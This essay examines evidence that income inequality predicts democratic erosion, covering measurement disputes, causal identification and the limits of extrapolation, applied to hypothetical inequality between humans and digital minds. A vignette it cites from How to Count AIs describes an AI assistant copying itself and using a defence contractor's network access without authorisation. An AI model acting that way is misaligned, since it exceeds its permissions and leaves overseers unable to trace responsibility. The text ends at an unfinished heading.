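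One of their checks adds country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. Inequality still predicts erosion, so the result cannot be due to permanent characteristics, such as colonial history or geography, or to experts consistently judging certain countries harshly. But fixed effects do not rule out reverse causation or causes that change over time, such as a commodity boom. At most 22 of the 92 countries can contribute to this check. In a logit model with fixed effects, a country whose democracy never eroded adds no information about inequality, because a baseline risk of zero fits its record perfectly at any level of inequality.

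Rau and Stokes also control for polarization, using V-Dem's rating of how strongly supporters of different parties dislike each other. Polarization is a significant predictor, but inequality remains one too, so polarization as V-Dem measures it does not account for the whole association. Adding the Gini coefficient to a model with polarization and the calendar year raises the AUC from 83% to 88%. We cannot tell from this control whether polarization transmits the effect of inequality or is a separate cause. Rau and Stokes think it probably transmits part of the effect, and if so, the coefficient on inequality with the control understates the total effect.

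Polarization may also be partly a result of democratic erosion. Rau and Stokes cite research on Poland and Turkey in which political leaders exploited long-standing inequality to deepen polarization. If leaders do this while attacking the courts, controlling for polarization means controlling for something the outcome helped produce, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

Rau and Stokes think reverse causation, in which democratic erosion raises inequality, is unlikely, and their evidence about leaders who eroded democracy supports them. Inequality fell under Morales and Correa, and even right-wing leaders such as Viktor Orbán and Narendra Modi favoured more generous spending than rival right-wing parties. If leaders who erode democracy tend to redistribute, reverse causation would make eroding countries look more equal, so it could not have created the positive association between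 inequality and erosion.

This argument is weaker for leaders who enrich their allies, and for effects that build up over decades. The political scientist Nathan Kelly warns in an appendix to *America's Inequality Trap* that a model with one outcome and a fixed list of causes will give invalid results when politics and inequality affect each other. Rutar cites a 2015 paper that used a form of GMM to try to deal with such feedback and found very little evidence that inequality affects the level of democracy. Almost all of his own GMM estimates were also statistically insignificant. These studies measured the level of democracy, not its erosion, so they don't directly contradict Rau and Stokes, but they show that the association is less secure once researchers try to remove feedback.

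### Looking for inequality that politics did not cause

The cleanest solution would be to assign levels of inequality to countries at random. Researchers cannot do this, so they sometimes look for an instrument, a factor that changes inequality and has no other connection with the political outcome. They then use only the part of inequality that the instrument predicts.

Cole (2018), in *Poor and powerless*, tried this with data from 136 countries between 1981 and 2011. The outcome was V-Dem's rating of how evenly rich and poor people share political power. The instruments were the infant mortality rate and the shares of the population under 15 and aged 65 or over. Each additional Gini point lowered political equality by 0.046 standard deviations with the instruments and by 0.023 in an ordinary regression.

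Infant mortality is a doubtful instrument because the political power of the poor helps to determine it, whereas Cole's method requires that the two be connected only through income inequality. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a study by Thomas Fujiwara of a new voting technology in Brazil in the 1990s, which made it much easier for illiterate people to vote. Government spending shifted towards health care and infant mortality fell. Cole's instruments passed a statistical test, but the test mainly checks whether they give similar results, and they could all be biased in the same direction.

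In *Unequal Incomes and Partisan Replacement*, Eldes, McCarty and colleagues (2026) used a more convincing instrument to study polarization in American state legislatures. They divided each state's 1990 income distribution into hundredths and calculated how unequal the state would have become if each hundredth had grown at the national rate for people in the same position. If high incomes grow quickly nationwide, a state that had many high earners in 1990 becomes more unequal in this simulation, whatever its own legislature does.

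Using the simulated Gini coefficient as the instrument, Eldes and colleagues found that inequality increased polarization. The estimated coefficient was 1.542, with the Gini coefficient measured from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.019 in the Gini coefficient, one standard deviation within a state, would widen the ideological distance between the two parties by 0.029, about 5% of the average increase from 1993 to 2022. An ordinary regression gave a coefficient of 0.037, indistinguishable from zero.

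The method assumes that the 1990 distribution affected later changes in polarization only through inequality. But states with many high earners may also have had different industries and larger cities, which could have changed their politics in other ways. Eldes and colleagues found no significant relationship between initial inequality and later changes in polarization, and they allowed each state its own trend. Both make the assumption more plausible, but a factor that changed along with national income growth, such as the rise of the technology industry, could still violate it.

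The large difference between the two estimates is also puzzling. If polarized legislatures make policies that increase inequality, the ordinary regression should exaggerate the effect, so removing this feedback should have lowered the estimate. Errors in measuring inequality would make the regression understate the effect, but they could explain the whole difference only if they made up most of the measured change in inequality. Even if the result is correct, it covers only the step from inequality to polarization, and only in the United States. It supports Rau and Stokes's view that polarization transmits some of the effect, but it doesn't show that polarization then leads to erosion.

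### The law that sets the gap

Endogeneity would be more severe with digital minds, because the law would have so much influence over the human-digital gap. It would determine whether they could own property, whether anyone could copy them and how much tax they or their owners paid. A single statute could move the digital share of wealth from zero to almost everything, or back again. The causal diagram has four arrows:

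- **Institutions → gap.** Legislatures and courts make the rules on ownership, copying and taxation.
- **Institutions → erosion.** Independent courts and a strong legislature make it harder for a leader to seize more power.
- **Gap → erosion.** A wide gap might weaken democracy, for example by increasing resentment.
- **Erosion → institutions.** A leader who controls the courts and legislature can rewrite the rules, including those that set the gap.

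The worry about digital minds is that inequality between them and humans could erode democracy. But institutions affect both inequality and democratic erosion, and erosion also changes institutions, so causation runs from erosion to inequality as well.

Suppose that in one country, a few AI companies have captured the government and persuaded it to bar digital minds from owning anything and to replace the judges who object. In another country, independent courts let digital minds keep part of what they earn. A researcher would find a wide gap between humans and digital minds and an eroding democracy in the first country, and a narrower gap and a stable democracy in the second. Yet the gap might have had no effect on democracy. In that case, giving digital minds more property in the first country would do little good unless someone also restored the courts.

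Something similar happened in the American South after Reconstruction, when states used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by their co-author Suresh Naidu, which found that these restrictions reduced the number of teachers per pupil in Black schools by 10 to 23%, with no significant effect on white schools. The same laws restricted democracy and widened the gap between the two groups, so finding both together is not evidence that the gap caused the loss of democracy.

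To separate the effects, researchers would need the gap to change while the law stayed the same. A sudden rise in the price of computer hardware might do this, since it would enrich digital minds more in countries where they already owned more hardware. Researchers could adapt the method of Eldes and colleagues by recording what digital minds owned in each country in a starting year and applying worldwide growth rates to those holdings. This would keep later national politics out of the instrument. But earlier law would have shaped ownership in the starting year, and countries that had allowed digital minds to own more would probably differ in other ways.

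Evidence about the direct effect of institutions would have to come from the opposite case, in which a country strengthened its courts but did not change its rules on ownership, copying and taxation. If democratic erosion became less likely while the gap between humans and digital minds stayed the same, a narrower gap could not explain the change.

Governments could also introduce a policy in stages, for instance by taxing the income of digital minds in some provinces before others, in an order chosen by lottery. Reverse causation could not explain a difference between the provinces, because politics would not have determined which provinces were taxed first. The tax would have to leave voting rights unchanged, and even then it might affect politics directly, rather than through inequality, by giving digital minds something to campaign against. Provinces also share a national government,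 so the experiment could measure changes in local politics but not whether inequality makes a president more likely to capture the country's highest court.

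## Measuring inequality when one group can be copied

Any such experiment would need a measure of the gap between humans and digital minds. Economists disagree about how to measure inequality even among humans in the United States, where tax records are detailed.

### The top 1% in the United States

The disagreement is about how much of national income goes to the richest 1%. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman find that this share has risen sharply since about 1980. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, find a smaller rise before tax and very little after taxes and government benefits. According to Brookings' *Measuring income inequality*, both teams use the same concept of income. Auten and Splinter compared their estimates of the top 1% share with the other team's original series:

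| | 1962 | 1979 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tax: Piketty, Saez and Zucman | 12.6% | 11.2% | 20.2% |
| Before tax: Auten and Splinter | 11.1% | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| After tax: Piketty, Saez and Zucman | 10.1% | 9.1% | 15.7% |
| After tax: Auten and Splinter | 8.6% | 7.4% | 9.1% |

Piketty's team has since revised its series. In a comment also titled *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) put the rise between 1979 and 2019 at 8.3 percentage points before tax and 6.4 after tax, compared with Auten and Splinter's 4.4 and 1.4.

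Both teams accept that the income people report on their tax returns has become much more concentrated. But tax returns cover only about 60% of national income, and researchers have to decide who receives the rest. In a new version of the comment from August 2026, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) give a formula for how each such decision changes the result:

new top share = old top share × Y/(Y + S) + s × S/(Y + S)

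Here Y is the income already counted, S is the added income, and s is the fraction of S that goes to the top 1%. Adding income raises the top share only if s is larger than the old top share.

The largest disagreement concerns partnerships, a common legal form for real-estate companies, oil and gas ventures and law firms. Tax law often lets a business deduct the whole cost of a machine in the year it buys it, although the machine wears out over many years, so the business reports less profit than it makes. In 2019 this untaxed partnership income came to 2.2% of national income. Piketty and colleagues assign 65% of it to the top 1%, and Auten and Splinter assign 11%. If the top 1% had a 15% share before this income was added, the formula raises their share to 16.1% using the first figure and lowers it to 14.9% using the second.

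On this item, Piketty and colleagues have the better argument. Auten and Splinter distribute the income mostly in proportion to deductions by sole proprietors, such as self-employed drivers, but national accounts data show that essentially all of it comes from partnerships. About 30% of partnership income does not appear directly on individual tax returns, so nobody can trace every partnership to its final owners. When Piketty and colleagues varied their assumptions about who these owners are, the top 1%'s share stayed between 55% and 72%.

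Other choices are harder to settle with data. After-tax national income includes government spending on defence, roads and schools, so researchers have to decide how to divide that spending among people. Auten and Splinter assign half of it equally to every person and half in proportion to after-tax income, because households benefit partly as equals and partly according to their means. Piketty and colleagues distribute it in a way that leaves inequality unchanged. Auten and Splinter also add sales taxes to the pretax income of the people who pay them, which lowers the top 1% share of pretax income by 0.8 percentage points in 2019. Piketty and colleagues object that sales taxes are not income anyone earns.

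Much of the attention has gone to tax evasion, which mainly affects the level of inequality rather than its trend. Auten and Splinter rely on audits, which found much hidden income on returns that reported business losses. The audits mostly didn't examine partnerships, so they may miss evasion by the rich. Piketty and colleagues calculate that the treatment of evasion explains only 5% of the difference between their pre-tax trend and Auten and Splinter's.

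Splinter had defended the estimates in a reply in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), writing that other assumptions change the top 1% share little. He and Auten later extended the series to 2022 and reported that improved methods had only modest effects, according to their paper's abstract in Unassuming Economist's *Income Inequality in the United States*. Piketty and colleagues called the partnership allocation an "error" in 2024, but in the 2026 version they write of methodological differences and attribute three quarters of the disagreement to eight of them. Auten and Splinter do not seem to have replied to that version yet. The economist Wojciech Kopczuk told The Economist, in *Why economists are at war over inequality*, that the competing papers together give "(wide) bounds for where the truth might be".

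If Auten and Splinter are right, the richest Americans' share of after-tax income has hardly changed since the early 1960s, so growth in that share cannot explain the recent erosion of American democracy. The association that Rau and Stokes found still holds when they exclude the United States, but most of the other countries in their data have less detailed records.

### How the SWIID fills gaps

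Rau and Stokes took their main Gini coefficients from the Standardized World Income Inequality Database (SWIID), which the political scientist Frederick Solt created. Surveys in different countries vary in whether they record income or spending, and whether they record income before or after tax. Many countries also go years without a survey.

Solt's solution starts from the Luxembourg Income Study, a collection of surveys that its staff have made comparable. Where a country has both a Luxembourg figure and another kind of Gini coefficient for the same year, the SWIID uses the relationship between them to convert other figures. Suppose a country's Gini coefficient in 2005 was 40 for income and 36 for spending, and its only survey in 2008 gave 38 for spending. If the ratio of 40 to 36 still held, the coefficient for income in 2008 would be about 42. If the country has no such pair of figures,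 the method uses data from similar countries, and it estimates figures for years without a survey from the years around them. The SWIID reports the resulting uncertainty with its estimates.

The economist Stephen Jenkins criticised this approach in the *Journal of Economic Inequality* in 2015. He questioned the model used to estimate the SWIID's missing figures and recommended the World Income Inequality Database (WIID) instead, with reservations. The WIID collects published figures and leaves users to handle the differences between them. Solt replied in the same journal that anyone comparing many countries has to adjust the figures, and that his adjustments were more accurate than the simple corrections researchers usually make. He defended them by comparing SWIID estimates with figures from the Luxembourg Income Study.

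That comparison is good evidence for countries with regular, high-quality surveys. It is weaker evidence for countries the Luxembourg study has never covered, where imputation matters most. Imputing from similar countries can also give a whole region the same error, which is a concern because the countries where democracy eroded are concentrated in a few regions.

### Agreement among four sources

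Rau and Stokes repeated their analysis with Gini coefficients from the WIID, the World Bank and the World Inequality Database (WID), and the association with erosion held in all three, as it had with Solt's data. They also used the WID's figures for the income and wealth shares of the top 1%, the top 10% and the bottom 50%. Eleven of these twelve models gave a statistically significant result, and the twelfth narrowly missed, with a p-value of 0.051. The finding is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of Solt's method.

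However, the four sources are not independent. The SWIID, the WIID and the World Bank use many of the same household surveys. The WID adds tax records and national accounts, but its US series comes from Piketty, Saez and Zucman, so it rests on the assumptions that Auten and Splinter dispute.

The five people in the earlier example earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 thousand dollars, and their Gini coefficient is 0.40. If the richest person refuses to answer a survey, the coefficient calculated from the other four answers will be 0.25. Four databases that use this survey will all report 0.25, and their agreement does not correct the error.

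The effect of an error like this depends on its pattern. If every country's Gini coefficient were five points too low, the estimated effect of each additional point would stay the same. But if surveys miss more of the rich in unequal countries, two countries with true coefficients of 30 and 60 might appear as 28 and 48. A regression would then attribute the whole difference in risk to 20 points of inequality instead of 30, and overstate the effect of each point. If the estimate were 0.067 per point, as in Rau and Stokes's simplest model, the correct figure would be about 0.045.

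All four sources also count only humans. This is not an error today, but including digital minds could change the Gini coefficient far more than resolving any of these disputes would.

### A Gini coefficient for two groups

The choice of unit already affects measured inequality among humans. American tax statistics count a married couple who file together as one unit and an unmarried couple as two. If 1,000 households become 1,100 because 100 poorer couples separate, the top 1% grows from ten households to eleven, and its share of income rises even though nobody's income has changed. In Auten and Splinter's calculation, correcting for the decline in marriage lowers the top 1% share in 2019 by 2.9 percentage points, more than any other adjustment they make to get from income on tax returns to their pretax figure. Both teams avoid the problem by counting people, which works because one person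 cannot become two.

Digital minds could be copied. To see how copying affects the Gini coefficient, suppose humans are a fraction p of the population and own a fraction r of all resources, and each member of a group has the same amount. If the average over everyone is μ, each human has μr/p and each digital mind has μ(1 − r)/(1 − p).

The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two random draws, divided by twice the mean. Two draws differ only if one is a human and the other a digital mind, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The difference between them is then

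μ × |r/p − (1 − r)/(1 − p)| = μ × |r − p| / (p(1 − p))

Multiplying this by the probability gives an average difference of 2μ|r − p|, and dividing by 2μ leaves

Gini = |r − p|

The coefficient is the absolute difference between a group's share of resources and its share of the population. Either group gives the same value.

Now take ten billion humans who hold 0.01% of resources, as in Shulman and Bostrom's 99.99 to 0.01 split, and vary the number of digital minds:

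| Digital minds | Humans as share of population | Humans' share of resources | Gini | Resources of one digital mind compared with one human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.999 | about 10 million times as much |
| 10 billion | 50% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 9,999 times as much |
| 100 trillion | 0.01% | 0.01% | about 0 | about the same |

The humans have the same resources in every row. Changing the size of the other group moves the Gini coefficient across almost its whole range, from near-total inequality to near-perfect equality. The middle value, 0.50, is an ordinary one, between the coefficients for the United States and South Africa.

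Ten million rich digital minds could bring about the move to equality by copying themselves until there were 100 trillion and dividing their property among the copies. No human would gain anything from it. Human population growth also changes the Gini coefficient, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could fit centuries of population growth into a fraction of a human lifetime.

The formula leaves out inequality within each group, which can only raise the coefficient. With 100 trillion equal digital minds, inequality among humans would raise it very little. If one human owned everything that humans had and the other ten billion owned nothing, the Gini coefficient for the whole society would be about 0.0002, which is close to perfect equality.

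### Shares, resources per head and living standards

One alternative is to report each group's share of resources. The human share stays at 0.01% no matter how many copies there are, so this measure best fits the idea of a human-digital gap. But it requires a clear line between the groups. If a rich person's brain were scanned and run as software, and the law gave the simulation their fortune, the human share would fall even though the simulation might consider itself the same person.

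The ratio of resources per head compares an individual in one group with an individual in the other. This is closer to what most people mean by inequality, and it matters to anyone who thinks every mind has an equal claim to resources. But the ratio falls from about ten million to one in the first row of the table to about one to one in the last, so it is as sensitive to the number of digital minds as the Gini coefficient is.

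Like the Gini coefficient, neither measure reflects total income, so neither shows whether humans live well. If total income were $1 quintillion (a million trillion dollars) a year, humanity's 0.01% would come to $10,000 for each of ten billion people. If the total were ten times larger, the same share would come to $100,000 each. But $10,000 would buy less food and housing than it does now if a growing digital population bid up the price of land and energy.

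When studying democracy, it is probably best to report group shares and human living standards separately. A society in which humans are comfortable but own almost nothing may face different dangers from one in which they own a tenth of everything and go hungry, yet both could have the same Gini coefficient.

### Models, instances, agents and owners

The discussion so far has assumed that the number of digital minds is known, but it is unclear what a census would count. *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, opens with a story set in 2030. Someone asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult a service built on another company's model and work with a group of small, cheap agents and the system that runs the house. Three months later, two FBI agents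 arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib ask how many AI actors the story contains. The assistant and its copies could be one agent, because they began identical, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. The small agents could be separate actors or parts of a larger one.

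An economic census would face the same choice. Suppose ten billion instances (running copies) of ten AI models hold 99.99% of resources, alongside ten billion humans. If each instance counts as a mind, the Gini coefficient is 0.50. If each model counts as one mind, the coefficient is 0.9999, even though the computers and bank accounts are the same. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original.

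The period a count covers also matters, since a digital mind may exist only briefly. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead to obsolete minds being frequently deleted and immediately replaced by newer ones. Suppose ten billion digital minds exist at any moment, and each is replaced so often that a thousand successive minds fill its place in a year. A census on one day would include ten billion digital minds, but a record of everyone who existed that year would include ten trillion. The Gini coefficient would be 0.50 by the first count and about 0.0009 by the second. Most human income statistics use annual income, and nearly everyone in them is alive all year.

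A third option is to count persistent agents, which may use many instances at once and outlive all of them. This requires sorting AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, which *How to Count AIs* calls the problem of "thick" identity. The paper proposes to solve it with the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that is run by AI systems and can own property, make contracts and be sued. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and only actions that carried it would count as the A-corp's own. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so an A-corp's managers would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. The paper argues that, over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent.

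A register of A-corps would let statisticians count legal entities, but not minds. The proposal is about legal responsibility and does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. One A-corp could contain a million beings with interests of their own, or none. Its managers might also split it into a hundred A-corps to reduce their taxes, which would change the measured Gini coefficient without creating any new minds.

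Finally, one could count owners. *How to Count AIs* also discusses "thin" identity, which connects every action of an AI system to a responsible human, and it requires that humans own the A-corps. If we credit all A-corp property to these humans, the digital share falls from 99.99% to zero. With ten billion humans and ten billion digital minds, the formula then gives |1 − 0.5|, or 0.50. The Gini coefficient is almost the same when digital minds own nearly everything, so it cannot show which group owns the property.

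### Equal resources and unequal needs

Even if we agreed on how many minds to count, minds with equal resources might not be equally well off. Economists already adjust for differences in need among humans. Two people who share a home need less than twice the income of one person living alone, so Auten and Splinter rank people by income adjusted for household size. Such adjustments are modest because all humans need roughly the same amount of food, warmth and sleep.

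The adjustment for digital minds could be very large. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy for one month of human life sustains 120 times as much digital life. Suppose that ten billion humans and ten billion digital minds all have the same income and that this ratio holds for everything they buy. The Gini coefficient for income is zero, but humans can afford only 1/121, or 0.8%, of the total years of life, so the Gini coefficient for years of life is about 0.49.

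The ratio would not be fixed, either. A digital mind with more hardware could think faster and so experience more time in each calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect twice the hardware to give about twice the experienced time at first, with the gains shrinking only near the limits of technology. A person who is already well fed and healthy cannot double their experienced time by doubling their spending. Some digital minds might need hardly anything, such as one Shulman and Bostrom imagine whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist.

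Dividing computing power equally would create a different problem, because a digital mind could run on its share directly, while a human would have to sell or rent theirs to buy food. If computing power became very cheap, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, a share that could run a digital mind for years might not earn a human enough to buy a meal.

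## Extending a statistical curve beyond the observed range

In the 99.99 to 0.01 split, with ten million digital minds and ten billion humans, the Gini coefficient is 0.999, or 99.9 on the scale from 0 to 100. The quickest way to predict how a democracy would fare under such inequality is to put that number into Rau and Stokes's simplest equation:

log-odds of erosion = −4.934 + 0.067 × 99.9 = 1.76

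The odds are e^1.76, or about 5.8, so the predicted probability is 5.8/6.8, or about 85%. At that rate, the democracy would be eroding in roughly 17 years out of 20.

A coefficient of 99.9 is about 38 points above South Africa's 62, the highest in the data.

### Inflation of 2 points or 200

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng 2006) is the standard treatment of this problem. It defines a counterfactual as any question about a case that nobody has observed, such as a forecast or a "what if". Its first example concerns inflation and the approval ratings of American presidents. With past data from the United States, a researcher could estimate fairly precisely how much approval would drop if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same equation would also give an answer for a rise of 200 points, but no sensible researcher would use the data for that question.

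When researchers fit an equation to data, they assume a shape for the curve at every value, but they can check that shape only where they have observations. If a straight line fitted to data on schooling and pay implies that one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income, it also implies that 50 more years add $50,000. A better statistical method would not help check this prediction, because nobody has that much schooling.

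King and Zeng call the resulting problem model dependence, meaning that the conclusion comes from the chosen equation and not from the data. They illustrate it with a straight line and a gentle curve that nearly match within the observed range but are far apart outside it.

### Three curves for the risk of erosion

The same thing can happen with Rau and Stokes's equation. It assumes that each additional Gini point multiplies the odds of erosion by the same factor, whether the coefficient rises from 30 to 31 or from 98 to 99. One alternative is to use the logarithm of the Gini coefficient, so that equal percentage increases have equal effects. This is an ordinary choice, and Rau and Stokes themselves use the logarithm of GDP per capita in their larger models.

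We can choose the logarithmic curve that agrees with the published one at 26.4 (Sweden) and 38.4 (the United States). The published log-odds at these values are −3.165 and −2.361, a difference of 0.804. The natural logarithms of 26.4 and 38.4 differ by 0.3747, so the slope is 0.804/0.3747, or 2.146, and the curve is

log-odds of erosion = −10.19 + 2.146 × ln(Gini)

The logarithm of 99.9 is 4.604, which gives log-odds of −0.31, odds of 0.73 and a probability of about 42%.

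Alternatively, further inequality may make no difference to politics beyond some point. If the risk follows the published curve up to South Africa's 31% and then levels off, it would still be 31% at 99.9.

| Gini coefficient | Published curve | Logarithmic curve | Curve that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.4 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 38.4 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 17% | 14% | 17% |
| 62 | 31% | 21% | 31% |
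| 99.9 | 85% | 42% | 31% |

Both alternatives are illustrations, not rival estimates of the risk, because nobody fitted them to the data. Anyone could fit a logarithmic curve to Rau and Stokes's public data and check whether it fits better than theirs. At a Gini coefficient of 62, the two curves in the table differ by about ten percentage points, so the data might show which fits better, although few countries are that unequal.

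No such check could rule out the curve that levels off, because that curve is identical to the published one for every democracy in the data.

### How far apart two curves can get

King and Zeng prove a general result about such disagreements. Call the two equations g₁ and g₂. Let X\* be a point in the middle of the data, or of a large group of observations near the question, and let x be the point we are asking about. The proof needs two assumptions:

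1. The equations give about the same prediction at X\*, so g₁(X\*) ≈ g₂(X\*).
2. Neither equation is infinitely steep. Between X\* and x, the prediction of g₁ changes by at most L₁ for each unit of distance, and the prediction of g₂ by at most L₂.

The disagreement at x is g₁(x) − g₂(x). Adding and subtracting the predictions at X\* leaves it unchanged but splits it into three parts:

g₁(x) − g₂(x) = [g₁(x) − g₁(X\*)] − [g₂(x) − g₂(X\*)] + [g₁(X\*) − g₂(X\*)]

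The size of a sum is never more than the sizes of its parts added together. By the second assumption, the first part is at most L₁ times the distance from X\* to x, and the second is at most L₂ times that distance. By the first assumption, the third part is close to zero. Therefore

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − X\*|, approximately

The possible difference between two equations' predictions grows in proportion to the distance from the data. This holds for any two equations, including ones nobody has thought of trying.

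The published and logarithmic curves agree exactly at a Gini of 38.4, so we can take that as X\*. In log-odds, the published curve rises by 0.067 per Gini point. Between 38.4 and 99.9, the logarithmic curve is steepest at 38.4, where it rises by 2.146/38.4, or about 0.056, per point. The distance is 61.5 points, so the curves can differ at 99.9 by at most (0.067 + 0.056) × 61.5, or about 7.6. They actually differ by 1.76 − (−0.31), or about 2.1.

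The bound is much larger because it allows one curve to rise as steeply as it can while the other falls as steeply as it can. A curve that fell by 0.056 per point from 38.4 would reach a risk of 0.3% at 99.9, compared with 85% on the published curve. If we had good reason to believe that more inequality never makes erosion less likely, we could exclude falling curves. The lowest remaining curve would then be flat from 38.4 onwards, with a risk of about 9%, and the largest possible difference would shrink to about 4.1.

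The second assumption excludes sudden jumps. King and Zeng point out that it still allows most of the equations social scientists use. But the risk of erosion might rise abruptly if, for example, one party became rich enough to buy every major newspaper. The bound would then no longer limit how wrong a smooth curve could be.

### Why the confidence interval does not cover the difference

One might hope that the confidence interval around the 85% would be wide enough to include the other possibilities. A rough interval is easy to calculate. Suppose we hold the prediction fixed at the median Gini coefficient of 34, where the log-odds are −2.66, and vary only the slope, across its 95% confidence interval of 0.034 to 0.100. At 99.9, which is 65.9 points further on, the log-odds then range from about −0.4 to 3.9, and the probability from about 40% to 98%. (An exact interval would also include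 uncertainty about the prediction at the median.)

This interval is very wide, but it excludes the 31% from the curve that levels off. It barely includes the 42% from the logarithmic curve, and only because the slope is so uncertain. With four times as many independent observations and the same estimated slope, the standard error would halve and the interval would shrink to between 66% and 95%, which would exclude both alternatives. Yet if all the new observations had Gini coefficients below 62, they would contain no evidence against a curve that levels off at 62.

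The confidence interval is calculated correctly, but it describes only how much the prediction would vary from sample to sample if the equation had the right form, and that form is in doubt. King and Zeng warn in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (2007) that confidence intervals can greatly understate the uncertainty for questions far from the data.

A study of civil wars by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis found that large United Nations peacekeeping missions helped countries stay at peace, but only seven of the 122 wars in the data had such a mission. *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (King and Zeng, 2007) reanalysed the study with one extra term, which allowed the effect of a mission to depend on how long the war had lasted. King and Zeng report that the two equations fitted the data about equally well. However, missions helped most after short wars in the original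 equation, while in the new one they helped most after wars of about ten years and had no statistically significant effect after short wars.

Doyle and Sambanis replied that their own equation fitted better and that the policy implications were not really opposed. King and Zeng answered that the two had reported only the most favourable of fourteen measures of fit. Whichever equation fits better, the two have different implications for where a government should send peacekeepers.

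### Two tests of distance

A Gini coefficient of 99.9 is obviously far from the data, but distance is harder to judge when an equation has several variables. King and Zeng recommend two tests that don't require fitting an equation.

The first test uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the observations. With one variable, it is the interval from the lowest value to the highest. With two variables, it is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the points on a graph. Estimating an outcome at a point inside the hull is interpolation, and estimating one at a point outside it is extrapolation.

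Imagine a dataset of three democracies and a question about a fourth, with a Gini coefficient of 55 and an average income of $45,000:

| Democracy | Gini coefficient | Average income | Distance from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | $50,000 | 0.49 |
| B | 35 | $10,000 | 0.72 |
| C | 60 | $15,000 | 0.45 |

A democracy with a Gini coefficient of 55 and an income of $45,000 is well outside the hull, even though both values are within the observed ranges. The hull is a triangle with corners A, B and C, and the side from A to C drops by $1,000 for each Gini point, reaching $20,000 at a coefficient of 55. The data include rich countries and very unequal ones, but none that are both. The same problem would arise with digital minds if they made an economy richer as well as more unequal than any today.

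The last column shows the Gower distance, which King and Zeng use for their second test. For each variable, we divide the difference between the question and the observation by that variable's range in the data, then average the results. The Gini coefficients span 35 points and the incomes span $40,000, so the distance to C, the nearest democracy, is the average of 5/35 and 30/40, or 0.45, almost half the width of the data. As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count the observations that are closer to the question than roughly the average distance between pairs of observations. This threshold was about 0.1 in the democracy data they examined.

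The second test is useful because the hull can contain large gaps. In Rau and Stokes's data, South Africa extends the hull to a Gini coefficient of about 62, so a question about a coefficient of 60 counts as interpolation even if hardly any other country is near that level. The Gower distance would show how few observations are nearby.

Many ordinary questions about democracy fail these tests. King and Zeng used a well-known dataset on political instability to ask what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996. That question was outside the hull because no autocracy resembled Canada in the other measured respects. The same question about Poland in 1990 was inside. Political scientists had been asking questions of this kind for half a century. King and Zeng then switched every full democracy in the data to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, one country-year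 at a time. Only 28% of the 5,814 resulting questions were inside the hull, and on average only a few per cent of the data were nearby.

### Can theory justify the extrapolation?

A prediction that fails both tests may still be correct. The political scientist James Morrow, commenting on King and Zeng's work, recalled a college friend who wondered what the world would look like if light travelled at 30 miles per hour. Nobody had observed light at anything near that speed, but Morrow thought the theory of relativity was well enough supported to give a credible answer. King and Zeng agreed that theory can guide predictions where evidence is missing. They added that in 1999 the physicist Lene Hau slowed light to 38 miles per hour in her laboratory, which brought observations much closer to the speed in the question. But they doubted that many political theories are strong enough to imply a particular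 equation.

Sambanis and the economist Alexander Michaelides made a more technical case for relying on theory in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (2008). They objected that the tests were too severe. They proposed treating the data as a sample from a larger population, and calling a question an extrapolation only if it concerned a value that the population could not contain. Under that definition, a researcher with a theory about the population could go beyond the sample without extrapolating.

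King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied with an example in which every observation has the value 0, 1 or 3 and the question concerns the value 200. If we assume that the population follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, any whole number from 0 upwards is possible, so 200 would raise no concern by Sambanis and Michaelides's standard. With a normal distribution, every number is possible, so no question would count as an extrapolation.

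The example also applies to inequality. A Gini coefficient can take any value between 0 and 100, so someone could assume a population of democracies in which 99.9 is rare but possible. Assuming that this value can occur would not tell us how often democracies with it erode, so King and Zeng are right on this point.

Sambanis and Michaelides have a better argument about equations with many variables. In their simulations, the share of questions outside the hull grew as they added variables or removed observations. They took this to suggest that the test mostly reflects the size of the dataset. King and Zeng replied that data with many variables really are sparse. If we divide each of ten variables into ten groups, we need ten billion observations to put one in every combination. They also reported an experiment on attitudes to trade in which 98.7% of the questions were inside the hull, so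 a realistic dataset can pass the test. But they had acknowledged in 2006 that the test becomes more conservative as the number of variables grows. None of this affects the 85% prediction, which uses a single variable and is far outside the observed range by any standard based on the data.

King and Zeng accept that theory could justify extrapolating further if a researcher were sure of the population, the form of the equation and that the equation still held at the new value. They end with Mark Twain's joke about the Mississippi, which had been getting shorter by 1.3 miles a year. At that rate, the river would have been over 1.3 million miles long a million years ago.

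Research on inequality and democratic erosion does not offer that kind of certainty, because political scientists still disagree about whether inequality endangers democracy at all, and if so, how. Even if they proved that inequality never reduces the risk, all three curves in the table would still be possible, and their predictions range from 31% to 85%.

### More inequality, or a different kind of party

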